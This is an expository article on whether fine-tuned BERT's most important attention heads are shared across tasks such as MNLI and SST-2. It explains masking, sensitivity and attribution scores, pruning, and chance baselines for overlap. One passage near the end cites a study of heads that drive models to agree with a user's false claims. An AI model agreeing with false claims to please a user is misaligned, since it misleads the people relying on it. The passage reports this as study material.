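# Whether important attention heads are shared across tasks in fine-tuned BERT

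## BERT's attention heads and the tasks compared

BERT is a neural network that converts text into numerical vectors, which a small classifier can use to label the text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the model in two sizes in *BERT* (2018). The smaller one, BERT-base, has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Many of these belong to its 144 attention heads, units that carry information from one word of the text to another.

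Fine-tuning adapts BERT to one task by training it further on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked as favourable or unfavourable. The fine-tuned model depends on some heads more than others. Researchers measure this with an importance score, which is how much the model's output, loss or accuracy on the task depends on a given head. The obvious way to test whether the same heads matter most for different tasks is to use two tasks with little in common: natural language inference, which requires comparing two sentences, and sentiment classification, which requires judging one.

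### What one head computes

BERT first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second text of the input. Twelve layers then update these vectors in sequence.

The layers follow the Transformer, a design by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Inside a layer, a head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. In BERT-base each of these has 64 numbers. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token *j*, its own included. A large product means a good match. The head divides the products by the square root of 64, which keeps them from growing so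 large that training stalls, and a softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors under those weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

In the sentence "The ferry was late because it had lost an engine", if the query of "it" matches the key of "ferry" in some head, most of the weight falls on "ferry", and the head copies part of what the model has encoded about the ferry to the position of "it". Training sets the matrices that produce such links, so people have to work out afterwards, if they can, what the head does. In BERT a token can draw on words to its left and right, whereas in GPT-style models it can draw only on what came before.

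One head yields one weighted average per token. If a word needs information from its verb and also from a matching word in another sentence, a single head can only blend the two. This is the reason for running several heads side by side, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues join the heads' outputs end to end and multiply the result by one more matrix. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write the same operation as a sum, which is easier to reason with:

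$$\mathrm{layer\ attention}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_o^{h}\, o_i^{h}$$

Here $W_o^h$ is the slice of the output matrix that belongs to head *h*. Masking a head sets its output to zero, which removes one term from the sum and leaves the other eleven terms in that layer unchanged.

The layer adds this sum to its input vectors, rescales the result, and passes each token's vector separately through a feed-forward network. Tokens can therefore affect one another only through the attention heads, which is a large part of why people study them. Twelve layers with twelve heads each give the total of 144. Each head above the first layer depends on the layers below it. A head in layer 9, for example, operates on vectors that all the heads and feed-forward networks in the first eight layers have already altered.

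### From one checkpoint to many task models

BERT gets most of its training before it is fine-tuned on any of the tasks. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained it on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, using two exercises that need no human labels. In the first, BERT predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens. A mask token replaces 80% of these, a random token replaces 10%, and the remaining 10% are left unchanged. In the second, BERT receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source, which it did half the time. The heads have therefore been trained on paired texts before they are fine-tuned on inference. The parameter values at the end of pre-training make up the pre-trained checkpoint.

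Fine-tuning adds only a small classifier to BERT. Every input begins with a special classification token (CLS), and a separator token marks the end of each text. When a task has two texts, both go into one sequence, so any head can link a word in one to a word in the other. After the last layer, the classifier multiplies the 768 numbers at the CLS position by a matrix with one row per label and applies a softmax to get a probability for each label. This matrix adds 2,304 weights for three labels or 1,536 for two. All other parameters start from the checkpoint, and fine-tuning updates them all, including the heads' matrices.

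Fine-tuning BERT takes little compute by the standards of the field. Devlin and colleagues used three passes over the training data for each of their classification tasks, and they report that any result in their paper can be reproduced from the pretrained checkpoint in a few hours on one graphics processor. Researchers can therefore fine-tune a separate copy for every task, or several copies for the same task with different seeds. A seed fixes the random choices of a run, such as the order of the examples and the classifier's initial weights, so different seeds produce different models for the same task.

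### The eight datasets

Seven of the datasets belong to GLUE, a benchmark of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled from existing collections (*GLUE*, 2018). The eighth, AG News, comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). The training sizes below come from *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

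| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Input | Labels | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | Pair | 3 | 392,702 |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | Pair | 2 | 2,490 |
| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to a question? | Pair | 2 | 104,743 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | Pair | 2 | 3,668 |
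| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | Pair | 2 | 363,846 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | Pair | Score from 1 to 5 | 5,749 |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Single | 2 | 67,349 |
| AG News | What is the topic of a news item? | Single | 4 | 120,000 |

Other papers give slightly different counts; Devlin and colleagues, for example, list 108,000 for QNLI. GLUE's creators replaced an early release of QNLI after finding that models could solve it as an easier task than intended, so older experiments may have used slightly different data.

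MNLI is the largest of the eight. To build it, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*) gave each crowdworker a sentence from an existing text, the premise, and asked for three new sentences, the hypotheses: one that had to be true given the premise (entailment), one that had to be false (contradiction), and one that might be either (neutral). In an invented example, the premise is "The ferry left the island at noon with forty passengers aboard." "Some people left the island by boat" is an entailment, "The ferry sailed without any passengers" is a contradiction, and "Most of the passengers were tourists" is neutral. The premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government reports, but only five genres supply training examples. The evaluation data cover both those five (the "matched"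 set) and the other five ("mismatched"), so a researcher can keep the task fixed and change only the kind of text.

RTE requires much the same judgement on news and Wikipedia text, with "contradiction" and "neutral" merged into "not entailment". QNLI is a less clear case of inference. Wang and colleagues made it from a question-answering dataset by pairing each question with sentences from the paragraph that holds the answer, and Li and colleagues classify it as question answering. In MRPC, QQP and STS-B, the model judges whether, or how far, two texts agree in meaning. Unlike entailment, that relation is symmetric. The ferry premise entails that some people left by boat, but people leaving by boat does not entail that forty passengers left at noon.

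Each SST-2 input is one sentence. An invented example is "The plot creaks, but the two leads are a joy to watch", with the label "positive". AG News also has a single text, made from the title and description of a news item, and *Learning to Skim Text* (2017) lists its four topics as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. "Single-sentence" is a loose name for such tasks, since the input can run to more than one sentence, but the model has no second text to compare it with.

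Inference and sentiment might rely on different heads. To label the ferry example, the model has to connect "boat" with "ferry" and "people" with "passengers" across the separator, whereas a film review requires no such matching between texts. The tasks might also share heads, because both involve working out what "but" or "not" applies to. MNLI and SST-2 differ in what the model has to judge, but also in the number of texts, the number of labels, the source of the sentences and the amount of training data. If their important heads differ, comparing these two datasets alone cannot show which of these differences is responsible. The other six datasets help to some extent. RTE requires roughly the same judgement as MNLI with less than a hundredth of the data, and AG News uses single texts, as SST-2 does, but has nothing to do with sentiment.

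### When two models have "the same head"

Comparing heads between two models requires knowing which head in one corresponds to which in the other. The architecture doesn't determine this. A layer's attention output is a sum over its heads, so swapping head 1 with head 7, along with all their matrices, would not change the output. If two BERTs were pre-trained from different random initializations, there would be no reason to expect head 1 of layer 4 in one to resemble head 1 of layer 4 in the other.

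Heads can be matched by layer and number across fine-tuned copies of BERT because the copies start from one checkpoint. For example, layer 4, head 1 had identical weights in an MNLI model and an SST-2 model before fine-tuning. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) rely on this in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, where they fine-tune one checkpoint on seven GLUE tasks and refer to heads by layer and number across all seven models.

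Heads that start from the same pretrained weights may not do the same thing after fine-tuning, which changes both a head's own matrices and the layers beneath it, and so changes the head's input. Head numbers also correspond only between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Google trained two versions of BERT-base separately, one that keeps capital letters and one that drops them. Michel and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues use the version without capitals, while *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) uses the version with them. Readers can compare these papers' conclusions about sharing, but can't match individual heads by number across the two versions.

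Li and colleagues avoid the problem of matching heads between models by training one model on several tasks at once. Layer 4, head 1 is then the same head for every task, so it is possible to check directly whether the tasks share a dependence on it. However, joint training may affect which heads each task uses, so the answer may not hold for models fine-tuned separately.

### Ranking, top set and function

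The statement that tasks share their important heads can mean several things, and the literature is not always explicit about which. It can mean that, across all 144 heads, those that score high on one task tend to score high on another. Hao and colleagues test this by correlating scores between datasets, under the heading of the "universality" of important heads. It can also refer only to the top-scoring heads. Li and colleagues, for instance, select the top 30% of heads for each task, about 43 of the 144, and two such sets can be compared by counting the heads they have in common. Or it can refer to function, meaning which tokens a head attends to and what information it passes on.

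Two tasks' head rankings can correlate well even if their ten most important heads are entirely different, for example if a hundred other heads are useless for both tasks. Two tasks could also have the same top set but rank the heads within it in reverse order. A head in the top set for both MNLI and SST-2 could have a different function in each. A head could also have the same function in both tasks but matter in only one. For example, a head that links matching words would still link them in a film review, where this probably helps very little. Importance scores can show whether tasks share a ranking or a top set, but learning a head's function requires looking at what it attends to, or intervening on it and seeing what changes.

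Function matters most for interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its parts. Suppose a researcher establishes that one head in an MNLI model connects a "not" in the hypothesis with the verb it denies in the premise. If that head also handles negation in an SST-2 model, and accounts of other heads carry over too, researchers could catalogue BERT's heads once and use the catalogue for every fine-tuned copy. If accounts don't carry over, each holds for only one model on one task, and researchers have to start again with the next. The ranking and the top set matter for a more practical reason: anyone who removes heads to make a model smaller would like to know whether a choice made on one dataset is safe on another.

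Researchers have also studied this question in models that generate text. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examines whether tasks share components of circuits, the small subnetworks to which researchers trace particular behaviours. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that components will or will not be reused in a new experimental setting. It also notes that both of its tasks end in a yes-or-no answer, so components that serve both might only be handling the answer. A similar problem could arise with BERT, because every classification task in the table has to combine its evidence at the CLS token. A head that helps with this could rank high on all of them without doing anything specific to inference or sentiment.

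## How the importance of a head is measured

To compare tasks, researchers first give each of a model's 144 heads an importance score. For BERT, they have mostly used one of three methods. Masking switches a head off and records the change in accuracy. The sensitivity score measures how steeply the loss changes when the head's output is scaled slightly up or down. The attribution score adds up the model's response as attention rises from zero to its normal strength. These methods can give different results for the same head in the same model, for reasons that are simple enough to work out by hand.

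### Masking

Michel and colleagues put a switch, $\xi_h$, in front of each head's term in the layer's sum:

$$\mathrm{layer\ attention} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h \,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is head *h*'s term for input *x*, and turning $\xi_h$ from 1 to 0 masks the head. Its importance is the accuracy that the model loses, with no retraining:

$$\Delta_h = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{all heads}) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\xi_h = 0)$$

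A negative value means that the model does better without the head.

Michel and colleagues masked heads one at a time in a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI and in an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches a human translation. The intact translation model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads that process the source sentence, only eight changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount when masked, and for four of those eight, BLEU improved. Most of BERT's heads also made little difference to accuracy on MNLI when masked individually.

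A harsher version of the test masks all but one head in a layer. In BERT, keeping only the best head of layer 9 reduced accuracy by 0.96%, the largest drop for any layer, while accuracy rose slightly in layers 2, 7 and 10. None of these changes was significant at the 1% level. In the translation model, the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which links the translation to the source sentence, was a clear exception. Leaving it with only one head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

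Effects this small are hard to rank. MNLI's matched evaluation set has a little under 10,000 examples, so a change in accuracy of 0.1 percentage points is a net change of about ten correct answers. Hao and colleagues calculated the same quantity on only 200 examples, where one answer changes accuracy by half a percentage point, so many heads probably tied. They found accuracy differences a much worse guide to pruning than the two gradient-based scores, perhaps partly because the sample was so small.

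Masking also requires much more computation when heads are tested in combination. Testing each head alone takes 144 evaluations plus one of the intact model, which is manageable, but there are 10,296 pairs and far too many larger sets to test them all.

Masking is appealing because it intervenes on the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that ablation, the general term for removing part of a model, remains the strongest available way to establish causal relationships in a network, though it has limitations. One plausible limitation is that, during training, the later layers never received an output of exactly zero from a head. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from losing the information the head carried.

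### The sensitivity score

Nothing in the formula requires the switch to be fully on or fully off. If it is a dial, one can ask how fast the loss changes as the dial moves slightly away from 1. Michel and colleagues use the size of that slope, averaged over examples, as a head's importance:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

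The right-hand side follows from the chain rule. Turning the dial by a small amount $\delta$ changes the layer's sum by $\delta$ times the head's output, which changes the loss by $\delta$ times the dot product of that output with the gradient of the loss. A head therefore scores high if it produces a large output in a direction that affects the loss, and close to zero if its output, however large, has almost no effect on later layers.

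The researcher runs a labelled example through the model, computes the loss, and propagates gradients backwards, as in a training step. This gives the slopes for all 144 heads at once. Michel and colleagues average over the training data or a subset of it, and the calculation is no slower than training. This efficiency helps explain why researchers still use the score. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026), for example, adapts it to models trained on tables, accumulating it batch by batch during training.

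If the loss changes almost linearly as a head's mask goes from 1 to 0, the slope at 1 can be used to estimate the loss without the head, instead of masking the head and measuring it. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which earlier work had already used to prune convolutional networks. It may be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a head entirely.

Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value of each slope before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes don't cancel out. For example, if a head's slope is 0.3 on half of the examples and −0.3 on the other half, the plain average is zero, even though the head affects every prediction.

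This measure discards the sign of the slope. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, records the slope both with and without its sign. A negative slope identifies a head that supports the correct answer, since turning it up lowers the loss, and a positive slope identifies a potentially harmful one. Without the sign, a head that regularly pushes BERT towards wrong labels can rank among its most important. Two tasks could even share a top-ranked head that helps on one and hurts on the other.

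The score also gives unequal weight to examples. With the usual classification loss, the gradient at the classifier's output for the correct label is the predicted probability minus one, so gradients further back are scaled by roughly 0.01 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and by about 0.4 when it gives 60%. Examples on which the model is unsure or wrong therefore dominate the average. A fine-tuned model has learned most of its training data well, so a ranking computed on that data may depend mostly on a fairly small minority of examples.

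**Normalising by layer.** Michel and colleagues then divide each head's score by the $\ell_2$ norm of its layer, which is the square root of the sum of the twelve heads' squared scores. This puts the layers on a common scale, but it also removes any overall difference between them, so a layer that barely affects the model's performance gets scores of about the same size as an essential layer.

The choice of norm can change how heads from different layers rank against each other. In a hypothetical example, all twelve heads in layer A have a raw score of 2, while layer B has one head with a score of 4, one with 1, and ten with 0. Dividing by the $\ell_2$ norm gives each head in A a score of 0.29 and B's second-highest head 0.24, so that head ranks below all of A. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the scores, gives each head in A 0.083 and B's second-highest head 0.2, so that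 head ranks above all of A.

*Why Can You Lay Off Heads?* (Chiang and Chen, 2021) compared the two norms, and no normalisation at all, on RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT with 384 heads. Chiang and Chen fine-tuned the model with five seeds on each of four tasks, including MNLI and SST-2, and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. The model kept more of its performance at the same level of pruning when the scores were normalised with $\ell_1$. This may not hold for BERT-base, but it means that a description such as "the top 30% of heads by sensitivity" is incomplete unless it states how the scores were normalised.

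### The attribution score

The attribution score of Hao and colleagues covers the whole range from no attention to full attention, whereas a slope taken at one point gives no information about the rest of the curve. The score adapts integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs, and treats the attention weights of one layer as the input.

Let $A$ hold the attention weights of all twelve heads in a layer, $A_h$ those of head *h*, and $F(A)$ the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The attribution matrix of head *h* is

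$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. At $\alpha = 0$, no token in the layer attends to any other. As $\alpha$ grows to 1, all the weights rise in proportion to their actual values, and the integral adds up how strongly the probability responds along the way. The matrix has one entry for each ordered pair of tokens, so it gives a separate score to, say, the attention that "boat" pays to "ferry".

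Computing the integral exactly isn't practical, so Hao and colleagues take the gradient at $m = 20$ evenly spaced points and average:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) \approx \frac{A_h}{m} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial A_h}$$

They reduce the matrix to a single number by taking its largest entry, and average that number over 200 held-out examples:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max\left(\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)\right)\right]$$

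Raw attention weights are a poor substitute for attribution scores, though they are much easier to collect. In one MNLI example that the model labels a contradiction, Hao and colleagues show a head with heavy attention between the separator token and other tokens. Those links receive almost no attribution. Most of the attribution goes to the links between "don't" in the first text and "I know" in the second.

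Attribution is closely related to the sensitivity score, because scaling a head's attention weights by $\alpha$ has the same effect as scaling its output by $\alpha$. Attribution scales all twelve heads of a layer together from 0 to 1 and adds up the slopes along the way, whereas sensitivity uses only the slope at 1. The attribution entries for all twelve heads therefore sum to $F(A) - F(0)$, the total difference that the layer's attention makes to the probability of the correct label.

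Because a head's attribution score is its largest entry rather than the sum of its entries, a head with one strong link outranks a head that spreads the same total over thirty weak ones. The score also leaves out links that lower the probability of the correct label, so a head that mostly lowers that probability will tend to score low on attribution even if it scores high on sensitivity.

Attribution also takes the most computation per example of the three methods. It needs 20 gradient computations for each layer, or 240 for all twelve layers taken one at a time. For 200 examples, that is 48,000 gradient computations, compared with 200 for the sensitivity score. Masking each head separately on the same examples takes 29,000 runs of the model, but each run takes less computation because it needs no gradients.

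### Two toy models

The differences are easiest to see in models small enough to solve on paper. Take a model with a single head, where *a* is the strength of the head's attention and the output is

$$F(a) = 1 - (1-a)^2$$

The output climbs quickly at first and levels off as *a* approaches 1. Masking the head takes it from 1 to 0, so the masking effect is 1. The slope is $2(1-a)$, which is exactly 0 at $a = 1$. A score based on the slope at full attention therefore gives this head no importance at all, although the model produces nothing without it. The integral of the slope from 0 to 1 is 1, which agrees with masking. The 20-step sum comes to

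$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} 2\left(1-\frac{k}{20}\right) = 0.95$$

and more steps would bring it closer to 1.

Saturation can be a problem in BERT when the model is already close to certain of the right label, because small changes to one head then barely affect that label's probability.

Now give the model two heads, either of which can do the whole job:

$$F(a,b) = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

The output is 1 when both heads are on or only one is masked, and 0 when both are masked. A researcher who masked one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Measuring sensitivity leads to the same mistake, because the slope for head *a* is $1-b$, which is 0 while *b* is fully on.

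Attribution does better if the two heads are in the same layer, because it scales them together. The slope along the path is then $1-\alpha$, so each head gets half of the credit. If the heads are in different layers, attribution also fails, because *b* stays at full strength while *a*'s layer rises from zero, which keeps the slope for *a* at 0.

| Measure | Single head | Each of two redundant heads, same layer | Each of two redundant heads, different layers |
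|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one head | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at full attention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution, exact integral | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution, 20 steps | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0 |

Redundancy therefore matters for any claim about a single head, and it could also distort a comparison of two tasks. Suppose heads *a* and *b* are nearly interchangeable in BERT. A slight difference between two fine-tuned copies could put *a* in the top set for MNLI and *b* in the top set for SST-2. A count of shared heads would then suggest a difference between the tasks where there is hardly any.

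### Pruning as a test of the scores

If a ranking of heads is good, removing the lowest-ranked ones should do little harm to a model's performance. Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with those with the lowest sensitivity scores, and plotted performance at each step. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of BERT's on MNLI (roughly 58 of 144), without noticeably harming performance. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply. They could remove up to 60% of BERT's heads on SST-2 and up to 50% on MRPC.

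They also tried ranking heads by masking them one at a time, then removing them in that order. This was slower and worked less well, even though masking measures the effect of removal directly. Noise is a likely explanation, because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong, while the loss changes at least a little on every example.

The gap between important and unimportant heads seems to develop during training. When Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning at every epoch of a smaller German-to-English model, performance in the first two epochs fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads were about equally important at that stage. From the tenth epoch on, the model kept 85 to 90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

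The early part of a pruning curve tests only whether the lowest-ranked heads are dispensable. Comparisons between tasks usually concern the highest-ranked heads, which are tested only when few heads remain. When Hao and colleagues kept only 10% of the heads on MNLI, about 14, the model reached roughly 60% accuracy if they chose the heads by attribution and 40% if they chose by sensitivity. Guessing among three labels gets about 33%, so the model did only slightly better than chance with the 14 most sensitive heads. With the 14 highest-attribution heads, it was still more than 20 points below the intact model's accuracy of about 83%. On MRPC, attribution did slightly worse than sensitivity, so the MNLI result doesn't establish that attribution is better in general.

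Part of the shortfall may come from using outdated scores. Hao and colleagues scored the heads in the intact model, then removed them in order of score. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), which proposes a different gradient-based score, points out that removing any head changes the gradients and representations in the rest of the model, so researchers should recompute the scores after each removal. For example, in the toy model with two redundant heads, masking either head has an effect of 0 at first, but after *a* is removed, masking *b* has an effect of 1.

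A head's importance score also depends on the rest of the network. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports that 22% of heads remained after pruning when only heads could be removed, but 49% remained when feed-forward blocks could be removed too, apparently because a model with fewer of those blocks relies more on its heads.

### Random pruning

All of this assumes that it matters which heads one removes. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed them at random. They used the same uncased BERT-base as Michel and colleagues and four GLUE tasks, and averaged three random draws at each level of pruning. These are some of their accuracies, in per cent:

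| Heads removed at random | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 91.22 | 91.66 | 92.88 |
| 50% | 83.02 | 90.90 | 90.04 | 92.00 |
| 70% | 80.40 | 89.83 | 86.85 | 90.86 |
| 90% | 75.08 | 87.44 | 81.80 | 87.11 |

Removing half of BERT's heads lowered its score by less than one point on average. With 90% removed, it still scored 75% on MNLI, well above the 60% that Hao and colleagues reached with carefully selected heads.

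Budhraja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs after removing the heads, whereas Michel and colleagues and Hao and colleagues did no retraining. The random-pruning result therefore shows that the surviving heads and the rest of the network can learn to do most of what the missing heads would have done, not that the scores are worthless. Budhraja and colleagues didn't fine-tune a BERT pruned by sensitivity or attribution for the same ten epochs, so we can't tell from their results how much choosing the heads carefully would have added.

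The researchers looked for heads that took over the work of the removed ones. On MNLI, the weights of the surviving heads changed by similar amounts throughout the network, not more near the removed heads. The position of the removed heads still mattered to some extent. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing all the heads from the middle layers hurt performance more, even after retraining, than removing them from an equal number of layers at the top and bottom. With six layers emptied, SST-2 accuracy was 87.84% when they were the middle six and 92.31% when they were the top three and bottom three.

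*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes a head's importance when all the other heads are held fixed from its importance when they can adapt to its removal. It also notes that if the other heads change too much, they no longer correspond clearly to the original ones, and conclusions about them may not apply to the original model.

The fixed version is the relevant one for asking whether MNLI and SST-2 share important heads, because that question concerns models that already exist. If layer 4, head 1 scores high in both models, then both models, as trained, depend on it. But inference and sentiment classification may not require that head, since a BERT fine-tuned without it might do just as well.

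### Recent checks on faithfulness

An importance score is faithful if it predicts the effect of intervening on the head. Recent work still finds a gap between heads' scores and the effect of removing them. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) scores a classifier's heads separately for the positive and negative cases that the classifier gets right, then removes the six dominant heads for each group. It tries three ways of choosing the six. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.007 to 0.015, to around 0.90. The paper suggests that other heads compensate, and leaves testing this to future work.

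The detailed results are less favourable to the scores than the small drop alone. Removing the six heads selected for negative cases using the paper's combined score reduced correct positives by 138 and correct negatives by only 9. Removing the heads selected for positive cases had the expected effect, reducing correct positives by 257 and increasing correct negatives by 50. But under all three criteria, removing either group mainly reduced correct positives. The interventions therefore didn't confirm the two different roles that the scores assigned to the heads.

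One response to redundancy is to switch off many heads at once. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) first ablated single heads and found that information flow from image to text was spread over many of them. It then introduced a score based on ablating 75% of the heads together, to reduce the influence of interactions between them. When more than half of the heads were off, fewer top-ranked heads were needed to reach the same faithfulness. The two-head toy model suggests why this could help. If *b* is already off, switching off *a* takes the output from 1 to 0, which reveals the importance that single-head masking missed.

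## How two tasks' important heads are compared, and what chance would give

To compare an MNLI model with an SST-2 model, researchers either correlate the importance scores of all 144 heads or count the heads that rank among the most important in both models. Either result means little unless it is compared with the agreement expected by chance and the agreement between two models of the same task, which may not share all their top heads.

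### Correlating all the scores

Pearson's correlation coefficient, which Hao and colleagues use, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If $a_h$ and $b_h$ are head *h*'s scores on tasks A and B, and bars mark averages over all heads, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_h (a_h-\bar a)(b_h-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_h (a_h-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h (b_h-\bar b)^2}}$$

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying all of one task's scores by a constant doesn't change it, which helps because losses on different tasks can differ in size. Dividing each layer's scores by their norm, as Michel and colleagues do, can change the coefficient.

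A head that is far from the average on both tasks adds a very large term to the top sum, so a few extreme heads can decide the result. Here are invented scores for ten heads:

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 40 | 50 |
| Task B | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 50 | 40 |

The correlation is exactly zero across heads 1 to 8, but 0.95 across all ten. A plot with one point per head, which Hao and colleagues provide, makes this easy to spot because two points lie far from the other eight, which show no trend.

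Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks, so it doesn't matter how far ahead the top heads are. It gives 0.48 here, which is still fairly high because two heads make up a fifth of the list. In a full-sized model with the same two extreme heads and 142 others whose scores are unrelated between the two tasks and spread like those of heads 1 to 8, Pearson's coefficient would be about 0.79 and Spearman's about 0.04.

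Spearman's coefficient has a different weakness because it gives the order of the bottom hundred heads as much weight as the order at the top. If those heads hardly affect either task, their order is mostly noise, which pulls the coefficient towards zero even when the top ten heads are the same for both tasks.

A significance test doesn't help much here, because a weak correlation can pass it. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports positive rank correlations between every pair of tasks in a language model with 66 billion parameters, all significant at the 1% level. That rules out a correlation of zero, but the correlation needed to reach that level is only 0.22 with 144 independent heads and about 0.04 with 5,000.

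Reporting several statistics is safer than reporting one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares groups of heads in language models using Spearman's coefficient, Kendall's tau (which depends on how many pairs of heads appear in the same order in both lists) and a measure of set overlap. The same two groups are the most similar on every measure in every model, so the finding probably doesn't depend on the choice of statistic.

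### Counting shared top heads

Suppose someone picks *a* of the 144 heads at random for task A and *b* for task B. Each of B's heads has an *a*/144 chance of being in A's set, so the two sets share *ab*/144 heads on average. For two sets of 43 heads, the size Li and colleagues use, the average is 43 × 43 / 144 = 12.8 heads, or 30% of either set.

The number of shared heads follows a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution for draws without replacement. Its variance is

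$$\sigma^2 = \frac{ab}{144}\cdot\frac{144-a}{144}\cdot\frac{144-b}{143} = 12.84\cdot\frac{101}{144}\cdot\frac{101}{143} \approx 6.4$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 2.5 heads, and roughly 97% of random pairs of 43-head sets share between 8 and 18 heads. If MNLI and SST-2 shared 13 of their top 43 heads, that would be no evidence of sharing, but an overlap of 25 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

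| Heads taken for each task | Shared by chance | Standard deviation | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 43 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 72 | 36.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 115 | 91.8 | 1.9 | 80% |

Two large sets of heads will overlap heavily by chance, whatever the tasks are. Pruning experiments often leave most of a model in place, and they can leave different numbers of heads for different tasks. If 100 heads remain for task A and 60 for task B, the overlap expected by chance is 41.7 heads. That is 69% of B's heads but only 42% of A's, so a percentage can't be interpreted unless the paper gives both set sizes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the overlap between two kinds of heads in language models grows as the researchers remove more of each kind. Chance alone would produce some growth.

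Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 43 that share 13 heads have a Jaccard index of 13/73, or 0.18, so the same overlap looks smaller. *CASS* (2026), which is about merging fine-tuned models, reports low Jaccard values between many tasks' top 20% of heads and a moderate value for coding and mathematics. Random sets of that size would score about 0.11. The paper also ranks heads by how far their contribution to a task exceeds their overall average, which favours low overlap because a head that matters equally to every task can't rank high on any of them.

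Comparing fewer top heads lowers the overlap expected by chance. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) sets the number of top heads per task to the square root of the model's total, rounded up, which makes the expected overlap about one head in any model. For BERT-base, that would be 12 heads per task. Pandey compares the top heads for recognising false statements with the top heads for agreeing with a user's false claim. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 are the same, or 12 times the chance level. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, 57 of the top 72 are the same, or about 56 times the chance level. The ratio is much higher in Llama even though the shared fraction is smaller (79% against 87%), because the highest possible ratio grows with the number of heads. Pandey therefore reports the fraction as well.

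### Why important heads cluster, and what to do about it

The *ab*/144 baseline assumes that every head is equally likely to be in a top set, which is probably wrong for BERT. Budhraja and colleagues, for example, found that emptying the middle layers usually did more damage than emptying the same number of layers at the top and bottom.

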